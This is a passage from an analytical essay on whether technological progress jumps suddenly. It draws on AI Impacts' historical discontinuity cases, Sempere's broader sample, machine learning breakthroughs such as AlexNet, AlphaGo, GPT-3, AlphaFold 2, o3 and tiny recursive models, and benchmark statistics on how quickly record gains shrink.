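But aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years by then. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. With enough range to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. However, no aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles until 1919, so the transatlantic record reflected all of that gradual improvement at once. The neglected approach in the two-region example also improves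 for some time before it affects the record.

The intercontinental missile also had to reach a threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The previous record for a military payload was 288 knots, so a large jump was inevitable if missiles crossed the Atlantic before aircraft became much faster. Grace suggests that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

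The size of a jump can depend on the measure, and nuclear weapons were a large jump in explosive power per kilogram. Gunpowder had half the power of TNT per kilogram in about the year 800, and the best explosive of 1942 had 1.85 times the power of TNT, so power grew by about 0.11% a year. In 1945, "Fat Man", one of the first nuclear bombs, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Reaching that at the old rate would have taken about 6,800 more years. In AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, ignoring gunpowder or assuming linear growth still gives a jump of more than 3,000 years.

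However, the same bomb may have been no improvement in cost. AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 2014 dollars. Building one more early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the whole cost of development is spread over the first nine bombs. The comparison shows no sign of a jump, though it is rough, partly because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

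The jump made by the SS *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's passenger ship, depends more on the fitted curve than any other case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships because there is no long record of ships in general. By an old measure of cargo capacity, the largest warships grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons. Reaching that size at 0.43% a year would have taken about 419 years from 1855, and only three had passed, so the ship was about 416 years ahead of the trend.

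The warships' growth had been speeding up, though. If we use their growth rate since 1804, about 0.83% a year, the jump is only about half as large. A hyperbola also fits the record well, because 1/tonnage³ falls in nearly a straight line. That line would reach zero in about 1869, when the tonnage would be infinite. A ship launched in 1858 could therefore be at most 11 years early, and that is the size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump on this curve. If we use weight instead of cargo capacity, the jump is 13 years.

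Neither curve predicted later ship sizes well. Ships did not become infinitely large, and Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who studied the case separately, found in *Discontinuous Progress* that about 40 years passed before another ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length. Using the hyperbola removes every jump of more than ten years from the warship record, where the usual method finds eleven in capacity and six in weight. But near 1869 the hyperbola would have made a ship of any size look ordinary, so its good fit is little evidence that the *Great Eastern* was unsurprising.

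### What the jumps had in common

Several of the ten events relied on a new physical principle or a new kind of machine, such as the telegraphs and aeroplanes that replaced ships. Nuclear weapons use the energy in atomic nuclei, which is far greater than the energy in chemical bonds. AI Impacts thinks this difference explains the jump better than the chain reaction does. The 1987 superconductor was a ceramic, while researchers had mostly worked with metal alloys. The leading theory had appeared to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

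However, a new principle does not guarantee a jump, as the smooth progress of particle accelerators shows. Grace also found that trends in basic physics were not especially prone to jumps.

Jumps were more common in neglected measures. AI Impacts separated measures of a product's main purpose from "features", which are desirable but not the main point, such as a ship's size. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, 2.0 of them large, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7, 0.3 of them large. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had two jumps in total, neither of them large.

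The speed record for Atlantic crossings rose in small steps from 1841 to 1909, while ocean liners competed for an unofficial title, the Blue Riband. Aircraft crews later cared less about the record, and it rose in larger steps. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that measures jump more when people pay less attention to them. The evidence is weak because the liners were all steamships, while aircraft technology was changing quickly.

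The Paris Gun is a more extreme example of a neglected measure. Its shells could reach an altitude of 42 kilometres, but this was incidental to the German army's aim of frightening Parisians from 120 kilometres away. The gun was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels. A similar gun may have been possible years earlier but not worth building.

Some of the jumps also came from large one-off projects. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* puts American spending on the bomb at roughly 1% of 1943 GDP, spread over a few years. But the money may not explain the size of the jump, because the prospect of a jump may have attracted the money. Physicists could see by about 1939 that a bomb was plausible, and there was little point in spending small sums on something that required a huge investment to work at all.

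Brunel's ship and the Atlantic telegraph depended on unusually determined individuals. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, led all five attempts to lay a cable and put in much of his own money. Grace thinks he may have made fast transatlantic messages possible years earlier, though he would have had little effect on the size of the jump once a cable worked.

Jumps often came with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that the best explosive went from 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 to five million times by 1960. She calls the link between jumps and changes of rate a quick observation that needs checking. If the link is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, though perhaps not for long. The Egyptians,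 for example, built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years.

### Why the sample may mislead

AI Impacts chose trends because somebody thought they might contain a jump, so it treats the 32% as a loose upper bound on the share of trends with a large, robust jump. The bound is loose partly because the researchers examined only part of some trends' history and may have missed jumps. The trends also overlap, and the Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 12 with large, robust jumps because AI Impacts measured the tallest structures in several ways.

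This selection affects which features the cases share as well as the total. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a later essay that drew on these cases, objected that other important technologies had developed without jumps. If people remember jumps better when they involve new physics or a single heroic project, those features will be common in the sample even if they don't make jumps more likely.

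Measuring jumps in years also exaggerates small gains in slow-moving trends. In 1569, Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then in existence by about two metres. Because progress had been so slow for so long, that counts as a jump of more than a hundred years, though not a robust one.

Whether there was any progress can also depend on the measure. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The 2,085-year jump was for sending a 140-character message, and there was no jump for sending a long letter.

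### A broader sample

To reduce the selection problem, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big to him: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

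Sempere guessed that a closer investigation would confirm a third of the twelve technologies (24% of the 50) as large and robust jumps in AI Impacts' sense, which would leave four, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher then compared the two studies, which had eight technologies in common. Sempere had listed seven of these as plausible big jumps. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust. That is close to the third Sempere assumed, but eight cases are very few.

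He also estimated how long technologies take to make their first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start if that was later, and leaving out printing. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that jump at some point. If only one technology in ten does, the chance for an arbitrary technology is about 0.1% a year. The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years, so the average is a poor guide to any one case.

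Sempere's sample is less biased than AI Impacts', but his judgements are less rigorous. He mostly relied on Wikipedia articles and suspected that his own interest in jumps made him see too many. Broad categories such as aviation also cover many measures, any of which might jump. He checked for this and found big jumps in 24% of both broad and narrow categories, though medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones.

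### Who is surprised, and by which measure

One critic of this kind of research objected that almost any event looks smooth if historians find enough data and choose the right variable. Coronavirus cases rose along a smooth curve, but that did not help most people prepare. The critic proposed asking whether a development was sudden for the people it affected and the decisions they had to make. For example, gradual progress in European shipbuilding meant little to the Aztecs.

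Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away like this. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, and he still counted it as a big jump because progress was so fast. The objection applies more strongly when people use smooth curves as reassurance. People get warning from a curve only if they are watching it and understand what it implies. In 1919, an aircraft engineer could have seen the transatlantic record coming more easily than a shipping company that followed only the Blue Riband.

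Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought 24% was reasonable for the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but he disputed many of Sempere's examples. He expects smooth progress on a measure when people are trying to improve it and have already found the easy gains. Nobody was trying to maximise the use of petroleum, so its use could soar whenever it replaced something worse. He would look instead for a jump in people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances.

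Shah made a similar point about transistors. The MOSFET, the type that later dominated computer chips, was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and its advantages took decades of work to develop. Another commenter said that computing power per dollar had improved at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959.

Shah did accept printing as a relevant jump. He estimated that Europeans were spending about 25,000 person-years a year copying manuscripts, but presumably far less looking for better ways to make books. This suggests that even an important measure can jump if few people are trying to improve the method behind it. Shah said he knew little about most of the technologies, so his verdicts on individual cases are tentative.

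He concluded that jumps are less likely in AI, where many people have been working for decades. That much work is a good reason to expect fewer neglected opportunities in the field as a whole, but a weaker one when most of those people are refining the same approach.

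## Machine learning's best-known breakthroughs against the trends before them

AI's early record fits Shah's expectation of few jumps. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that improvements in areas such as chess and Go were mostly incremental and formed fairly smooth curves. AI Impacts adds that several kinds of machine learning had "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy" over the decades before 2013, though this measure exaggerates a slowdown as accuracy approaches 100%.

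The usual counterexamples are AlexNet, AlphaGo, the transformer and the GPT models that use it, AlphaFold 2, and the reasoning models o1 and o3. All of them come from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

### AlexNet (2012)

In the annual ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010, teams built programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

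The first winners measured hand-designed features of each image, such as the directions of edges, and fed them to a support vector machine, a simpler method for separating categories. AlexNet was a *convolutional network*, which learns its own features by sliding small filters across the image. Yann LeCun had developed such networks about twenty years earlier. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, one of his systems at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. But neural networks did poorly on larger images, and by 2008 many researchers had turned to other methods. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that no team entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011.

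The winning errors below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and, for 2015, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Error | Cut from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |

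No other team got below 25% in 2012. The runner-up had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

Even so, AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet only three years ahead of the trend when measured by error rate, four years by the logarithm of the error rate and six years by the reciprocal of the error rate, all short of a ten-year jump.

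This finding is weak because the earlier trend consists of only two points, the 2010 and 2011 winners, and the assumed rate of progress depends entirely on the gap between them. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". If the 2010 winner had got 26.8% of images wrong instead of 28.2%, the jump on the logarithmic scale would have been almost 11 years instead of four. Counting 2012 as a year in which the rest of the field made no progress would also halve the earlier rate and put AlexNet about 8, 10 or 13 years ahead on the three scales.

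The change in the later rate is much clearer. Halving the error would have taken about eight years at the pace of 2010 to 2011, but took about 1.4 years at the pace of 2012 to 2015. The reductions in error in 2014 and 2015 were proportionally larger than AlexNet's, so AlexNet looks more like the start of a faster trend than a lone jump. The blogger srconstantin first described progress in image recognition as levelling off, then retracted this because the improvement from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear on a logarithmic scale, apart from a jump in 2012.

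AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that image classifiers took more than 14 years to match untrained people, but only three more to beat a trained person. The untrained people's median error was 19% in an informal test with five volunteers, and the trained person's error was 5.1%.

The main change since the 1990s was scale. Understanding AI describes few design differences between AlexNet and LeCun's networks, but AlexNet had 60 million parameters, while a 1998 network of LeCun's had 60,000. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet on 1.3 million images, as they report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They used two graphics processors (GPUs), which made training hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor.

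More data and compute alone cannot explain AlexNet's lead. Every team had the same images, and the University of Amsterdam had already used a GPU to train its support vector machine in 2011. A reader of Understanding AI's article suggested that the sceptics had been right about each component separately and that only the combination worked. One would expect this on a rugged landscape, where the benefit of each change depends on the others.

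There were earlier signs. In 2009, Geoffrey Hinton's group trained a speech recogniser on GPUs, and the quality of the results surprised him. In a 2011 contest to recognise German traffic signs, convolutional networks from a Swiss laboratory made fewer errors than people did.

### AlphaGo (2016)

The board game Go has far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to check them all. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Extra processors became useful again once programmers adopted *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out many random games from a position and concentrates on the moves that win most often.

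DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with two deep networks. A *policy network*, trained on about 30 million positions from human games, suggested promising moves. A *value network*, trained on games the program played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) says that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away.

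"Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" measured playing strength in Elo points. A player with a 230-point lead wins about 79% of games, an advantage of roughly one amateur rank. Fan Hui's rating was 2,908.

| Program | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program tested | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo with neither deep network | 48 CPUs | 1,457 |
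| AlphaGo with the policy network only | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,416 |
| Full AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
| Full AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| Full AlphaGo | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| Full AlphaGo | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3,168 |

Running on a single machine with eight GPUs, AlphaGo was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about four amateur ranks. How many years of progress that lead represents depends on which earlier period we compare it with. The leading programs rose by roughly nine ranks in the five years after 2006, and at that pace four ranks would take a little over two years. Between 2011 and 2015 they gained only about one rank, and at that pace AlphaGo's lead would take about 17 years.

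Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argues in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo's strength is much less surprising given the staff and hardware behind it. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while rival programs had far smaller teams. It also used much more hardware, and with a single GPU AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. Brundage points out that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year.

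Deep networks were already improving other Go programs. Facebook's program had risen by two or three ranks within months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached a rank above Crazy Stone's in January 2016. Without DeepMind, the record would probably still have risen faster than before, but by less than it did.

Hardware can explain only part of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs. Without its neural networks, AlphaGo's tree search on 48 CPUs was weaker than Crazy Stone on 32. The policy network added 959 Elo points and the value network another 474. The networks needed GPUs to run quickly, but earlier programs would have had little use for GPUs. Once the networks were in place, returns to hardware diminished steeply. Going from one GPU to eight added about 700 points, while going from eight GPUs to 280, with 40 times as many CPUs, added about 280 points.

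Yudkowsky draws a different conclusion from the same facts. In a passage in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he accepts that AlphaGo contained little new technology but points out that it broke the trend in playing strength. On his view, performance can jump even when the underlying technology improves gradually. Brundage's adjustment for hardware and effort helps explain the break after the fact, but to predict it in 2014, a forecaster would have had to guess that a large company was about to spend so much on Go.

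AlphaGo made even larger gains after it beat Fan Hui. In 2017, it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Five months later, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which combined the policy and value networks into one and learned without human games (World Economic Forum, 2017). AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. DeepMind rated it at 5,185, about 2,000 points above the program that had beaten Fan Hui, though ratings from games between related programs can exaggerate differences.

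Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that computers took more than 30 years to go from human-beginner to superhuman level. AlphaGo defeated a European champion and, less than two years later, the world's best player. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, AlphaGo's published method helped other teams build programs that by 2017 could sometimes beat very strong professionals.

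### The transformer and the GPT models (2017–2020)

In the mid-2010s, the leading language programs used LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Since 2014, researchers had been adding a mechanism called *attention*, which lets a network draw directly on whichever other words matter most. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues kept attention but discarded word-by-word reading. Their network, the transformer, could process all the words in a sentence in parallel during training, which suited GPUs well.

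The transformer improved modestly on the previous record in machine translation. Researchers score translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On English to German, the best version of Google's 2016 system scored 26.3 and the transformer scored 28.4.

The improvement in efficiency was much larger. A small transformer scored 27.3 with about a seventh of the training compute used for a single copy of Google's network, which scored 24.6. Laboratory comparisons also suggest that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale.

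The trend in translation before the transformer is hard to establish. srconstantin compared BLEU scores from that period and could not tell whether neural networks had raised them at all, although people rated Google's neural translations much more highly than its old ones. The comparison mixed different languages and tests, so it could easily have missed a real gain.

OpenAI then trained transformers to predict the next word in large collections of text. Its first GPT, in 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many as the first GPT. Others had already pre-trained models on text, but few had been willing to spend so much on one language model.

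A common measure for language models is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, the record before GPT-2 was 46.5. GPT-2 lowered it to 35.8 and GPT-3 to 20.5. Earlier models had learned only from the collection's small training set, so the GPT models' advantage came partly from training on far more text.

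Plotted against compute, GPT-3 was no surprise. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, fitted the scaling law

*L* = 2.57 · *C*^(−0.048)

to their models, measuring compute in petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute lowers the error by about 10%, and GPT-3 fell close to the line. The same models could look abrupt on particular tasks. A version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right about half the time, while the full GPT-3 was nearly perfect.

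The transformer was a jump in efficiency, though it barely improved on the record of the day. GPT-3 improved on the record by a wide margin, but its performance followed scaling laws for transformers that OpenAI researchers had published four months earlier. Anyone who believed those laws would continue to hold and knew how much compute OpenAI would use could have predicted the result.

### AlphaFold 2 (2020)

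Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. In the CASP contest, held every two years, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organisers score predictions from 0 to 100 by how many amino acids are close to their true positions, and they regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

Programs before DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 compared related proteins from different species. If two amino acids tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The programs used these clues to predict contacts, then built a shape in a separate step. AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare the sequences, and a single network learned the whole task, from sequences to the positions of atoms.

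On the hardest proteins, the median score of the best team stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's score was an enormous jump relative to the flat decade, but it was only about a year ahead of the trend from 2016 to 2018, which would have reached about 77 in 2020.

Signs that the flat decade was ending appeared before the first AlphaFold. The best team's predicted contacts were right 27% of the time in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. Better contacts did not immediately produce much better shapes, so this progress was less visible in the main score.

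Compute explains less of AlphaFold 2's gain than of GPT-3's. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports training on 128 processor cores for less than two weeks. The data had grown gradually, as laboratories published about 170,000 protein structures over several decades, and other teams could use them too. Most of the gain over rivals therefore seems to have come from a better method and a large, skilled team. After DeepMind described the general approach, a University of Washington group came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2021 with a similar network of its own.

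### Reasoning models (2024)

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that succeed. Laboratories had already used reinforcement learning on chatbots, but mostly to make their answers more agreeable to people.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, and its later model o1 solved 74%. OpenAI's charts show o1's accuracy rising fairly smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering. OpenAI did not publish the total training compute, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from extra resources.

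The most famous result came from its successor, o3, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid being transformed, and the solver must work out the rule. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, first put the cost at about $20 a task and later raised its estimate to about $200. With 172 times the compute, the preview scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public training puzzles, which ARC Prize permits but which makes comparison with other models harder.

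This jump was very large for general language models but modest for the best score by any system. General models had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, and at that pace o3's gain would have taken more than 50 years. Programs designed for the puzzles, tested on a different hidden set, had gone from 33% to 55.5% during 2024 alone. At that pace, the rise from 55.5% to o3's 75.7% would have taken less than a year.

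The underlying techniques were again already known. In 2022, researchers showed that language models did better when prompted to reason step by step, and others trained models on their own successful chains of reasoning. The method also proved easy to reproduce. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised one of its models' AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%.

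Reasoning models may also have sped up later progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising faster in 2024, but many other things about the models changed that year, so the timing is only suggestive.

### Old ideas, early signs and later rates

Most of these breakthroughs revived or extended an older idea once hardware or data allowed it. Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old in 2012. AlphaGo's tree search dated from 2006, and in the early 1990s a backgammon program had learned to judge positions by playing against itself. AlphaFold 2 fits this pattern least well, because its gain depended more on a new design than on a sudden increase in resources.

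Convolutional networks count as a new region in 2011 because hardly anyone in the ImageNet contest was using them, even though the idea was old. GPT-3 is better described as a known direction taken much further than before. AlphaGo is harder to classify because it added a neglected component to the leading method.

Several breakthroughs changed the later rate of progress more than they improved the record at the time. The transformer raised the best translation score by two points, but nearly all the leading language models that followed used it. ImageNet errors fell faster after AlexNet, and Go ratings rose more after the Fan Hui match than at the match itself. AlphaFold 2 was an exception. Its score on single proteins was so close to the limit that later teams had little left to gain there and turned to harder problems, such as how proteins fit together.

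Each breakthrough had a visible precursor one to three years earlier. A forecaster could have used these precursors only by telling them apart from equally promising results that led to no breakthrough.

### Candidates that did not break through

In 2017, many people expected *capsule networks* to replace convolutional ones. AlexNet had vindicated Hinton's faith in neural networks, but he thought that convolutional networks discarded too much information about where the parts of an object are. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents a part together with its position and orientation. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) reported an error of 0.25% on handwritten digits, close to the best result at the time.

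On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, capsule networks had an error of 10.6%, when the best convolutional networks were below 4%. "Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" noted that convolutional networks had done about as badly when first tried on that test. The neglected approach in the two-region example was in the same position as capsule networks. But capsule networks never caught up on large images, and most researchers lost interest.

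The failure of capsule networks may not show that the idea was bad. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, found that existing chips and software ran capsule networks very inefficiently, because engineers had optimised both for standard networks. Convolutional networks were in a similar position in 2005, when they also lacked suitable hardware.

Other candidates faded too. DeepMind's *differentiable neural computer* (2016) was a network with a separate memory it could read and write, and it learned to plan routes on the London Underground. But it was slow and difficult to train, and transformers soon took over most of the tasks it might have been used for. In 2024, *Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, which learn the shape of each neuron's response as well as the strength of its connections, attracted hundreds of follow-up papers. A comparison later that year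 found that, with the same number of parameters or the same compute, ordinary networks did better on most tasks other than fitting formulas.

A list of successes overstates how often exploration succeeds because it omits the approaches that researchers tried and abandoned. Nobody has counted all of those, so we cannot calculate a success rate. Counting them would be difficult anyway, because an approach that looks like a failure can succeed later. An observer in 2005 would have listed convolutional networks as a failure.

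### Very small recursive models

The clearest recent candidate for a sudden jump is a group of tiny networks that solve puzzles by applying the same few layers over and over. These recursive models improve a draft answer through many rounds of computation, rather than relying on a large number of parameters as most large language models do.

In 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) started the current interest. It has 27 million parameters and combines a fast module for detailed computation with a slow one for planning. It learned a hard form of Sudoku from about 1,000 puzzles and solved 55% of the test puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaced the two modules with one small network and solved 87.4%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters, and the paper describing it won the competition's first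 prize for papers.

Reusing layers is also an old idea by the field's standards. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trace it to earlier work on networks that repeat a layer and control when the repetition stops.

Several researchers have since investigated why these models work. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained HRM, TRM and a later version, the Universal Reasoning Model (URM), using the same data format and tests. They also trained a non-recursive network for comparison and built an improved model. The ARC-AGI scores are based on two attempts per puzzle.

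| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recursive network | – | 18.3% | 33.5% | 1.7% |
| HRM | 27 million | 50.0% | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 87.4% | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| URM | 7 million | 77.6% | 53.3% | 7.5% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 13.6 million | 98.4% | 59.5% | 11.7% |

Recursion greatly improves results on Sudoku. It matters less on ARC-AGI-1, where the non-recursive network already solves a third of the puzzles. The ARC-AGI-2 scores are too low to support fine distinctions between models. Of that test's 120 puzzles, the best model solved 14 and URM solved nine. TRM solved three (2.5%) in this retraining, compared with the 8% that ARC Prize reported.

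The two-speed design that gave HRM its name seems to matter little. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that HRM's gains may come largely from recursion itself. Shakhvalieva and colleagues found that separate fast and slow modules helped slightly on some tasks and hurt on others. The largest gains came from keeping each update small and controlled, and from choosing how many of the repeated steps to train through. Their model got 71% of arithmetic puzzles right when the target numbers lay outside the range in its training data, compared with 36% for TRM.

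One would expect quick gains like these in a research area that few people have explored. Errors on hard Sudoku fell from 45% to under 2% in little more than a year. Gains on ARC-AGI have been slower. The simplified version by Glass and colleagues improved on TRM's published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and only 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2. The best recursive score in the table is also below the 75.7% that o3 reached in 2024 on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and newer large models have scored higher still.

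The small models could lower costs, since they use a tiny fraction of a large model's parameters. But these researchers train a separate model for each kind of puzzle, and for ARC-AGI the training includes the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers to the puzzles themselves. Success on these puzzles is weak evidence of ability in conversation, programming or research. Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest a more limited role, in which a large language model would use a small recursive one to solve narrow problems such as route-finding.

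## What benchmark records and capability indexes show

The breakthroughs in the previous section are famous because they were large, so they are a poor guide to how often large gains occur. Results on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems, include the small gains too. Data from hundreds of benchmarks can show how quickly gains shrink and how often a large gain follows a run of small ones.

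### How gains shrank on 435 benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps between records grow slowly if at all. They also measured how much each record improved on the previous one, using results up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, a website that listed the best published scores in machine learning. Their data covered 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, all with scores between 0% and 100%. They measured each improvement in log-odds, so a fall in error from 10% to 4% counts about as much as a fall from 1% to 0.4%.

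Their model is

log(*g*) = *α* + *β* log(*t*) + *ε*,

where *g* is the gain from one record to the next, *t* is the number of records so far and *ε* is luck. The value of *α* sets the typical size of a benchmark's first gain. The slope, *β*, sets how fast gains shrink after that.

Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to 254 benchmarks with at least four record results each, leaving out each benchmark's last gain. They estimated a slope of −0.57, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.46. At that slope, the typical gain falls by about a third each time the number of records doubles, and the tenth gain is about 27% of the first.

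The model's average error in predicting the held-out gains was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change. This measure of error gives extra weight to large misses. Gains therefore shrink even when measured in log-odds, where the 100% limit on scores does not make them smaller.

The shrinkage may partly reflect how people report results. A popular benchmark attracts more teams. If they publish ten small improvements a year instead of two large ones, the gain per record falls even if yearly progress stays the same.

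### How often a large gain follows small ones

To show how likely a jump is, Erdil and Sevilla round the slope to −0.5 and suppose that a benchmark's first gain was 1 unit of log-odds. After about 55 records, the median gain is 0.135 units, which would lower a 10% error rate to about 8.9%.

Gains vary widely around the median, though, and about one in fifty should be at least 7.4 times as large as the median. After 55 records, a gain 7.4 times the median would be 1 unit, as big as the first gain, and would cut a 10% error rate to 3.9%. Roughly 2% of the model's actual misses were off by a factor of that size, which matches the expected rate.

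The example goes well beyond the data, because no benchmark in the study had more than 13 improvements. With the fitted slope of −0.57, the median gain after 55 records would also be a little smaller, at 0.10 units.

AI Impacts counts a gain as a discontinuity only if it puts the record at least ten years ahead of trend. A gain seven times the usual size can fall short of that. On a benchmark whose record improves every six months, it would put the record about three years ahead. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that sudden large improvements in machine learning are rare but possible.

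They also model every surprise as a one-off. In the video-game records they studied alongside the benchmarks, a few games switched abruptly from slow to faster progress. They left out these trend breaks because there were too few to model. The model can therefore represent a single jump but not a lasting speed-up like the one after AlexNet, when image-recognition errors kept falling faster than before.

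### Why a slope above −1 shows no sign of a floor

The slope also determines whether a benchmark's total gain approaches a limit. The table shows the total gain after different numbers of improvements, assuming the first adds 1 unit and the rest follow the median exactly.

| Slope | Total after 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| −1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 | none |
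| −0.573 | 4.6 | 15.0 | 42.9 | none |

With a slope of −2, the gains shrink so fast that their total never exceeds about 1.64 units, so the error rate approaches a floor above zero. With a slope of −1 or higher, the total keeps growing and the error rate can get arbitrarily close to zero. The estimated slope for machine learning is well above −1, so Erdil and Sevilla saw no sign that progress was approaching a floor. The slope for video games was −0.93, too close to −1 for them to tell whether records were approaching one.

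This is weak evidence that no floor exists. Erdil and Sevilla suspect that most benchmarks have one, and they expect gains to shrink faster as systems approach it. They tried a version of the model in which each gain is a fixed percentage smaller than the last. Gains that shrink this way add up to a finite limit, so this version implies a floor. Its average error was 17.3%, only slightly worse than the other version's 16.9%, and the records were too short to show which version is right.

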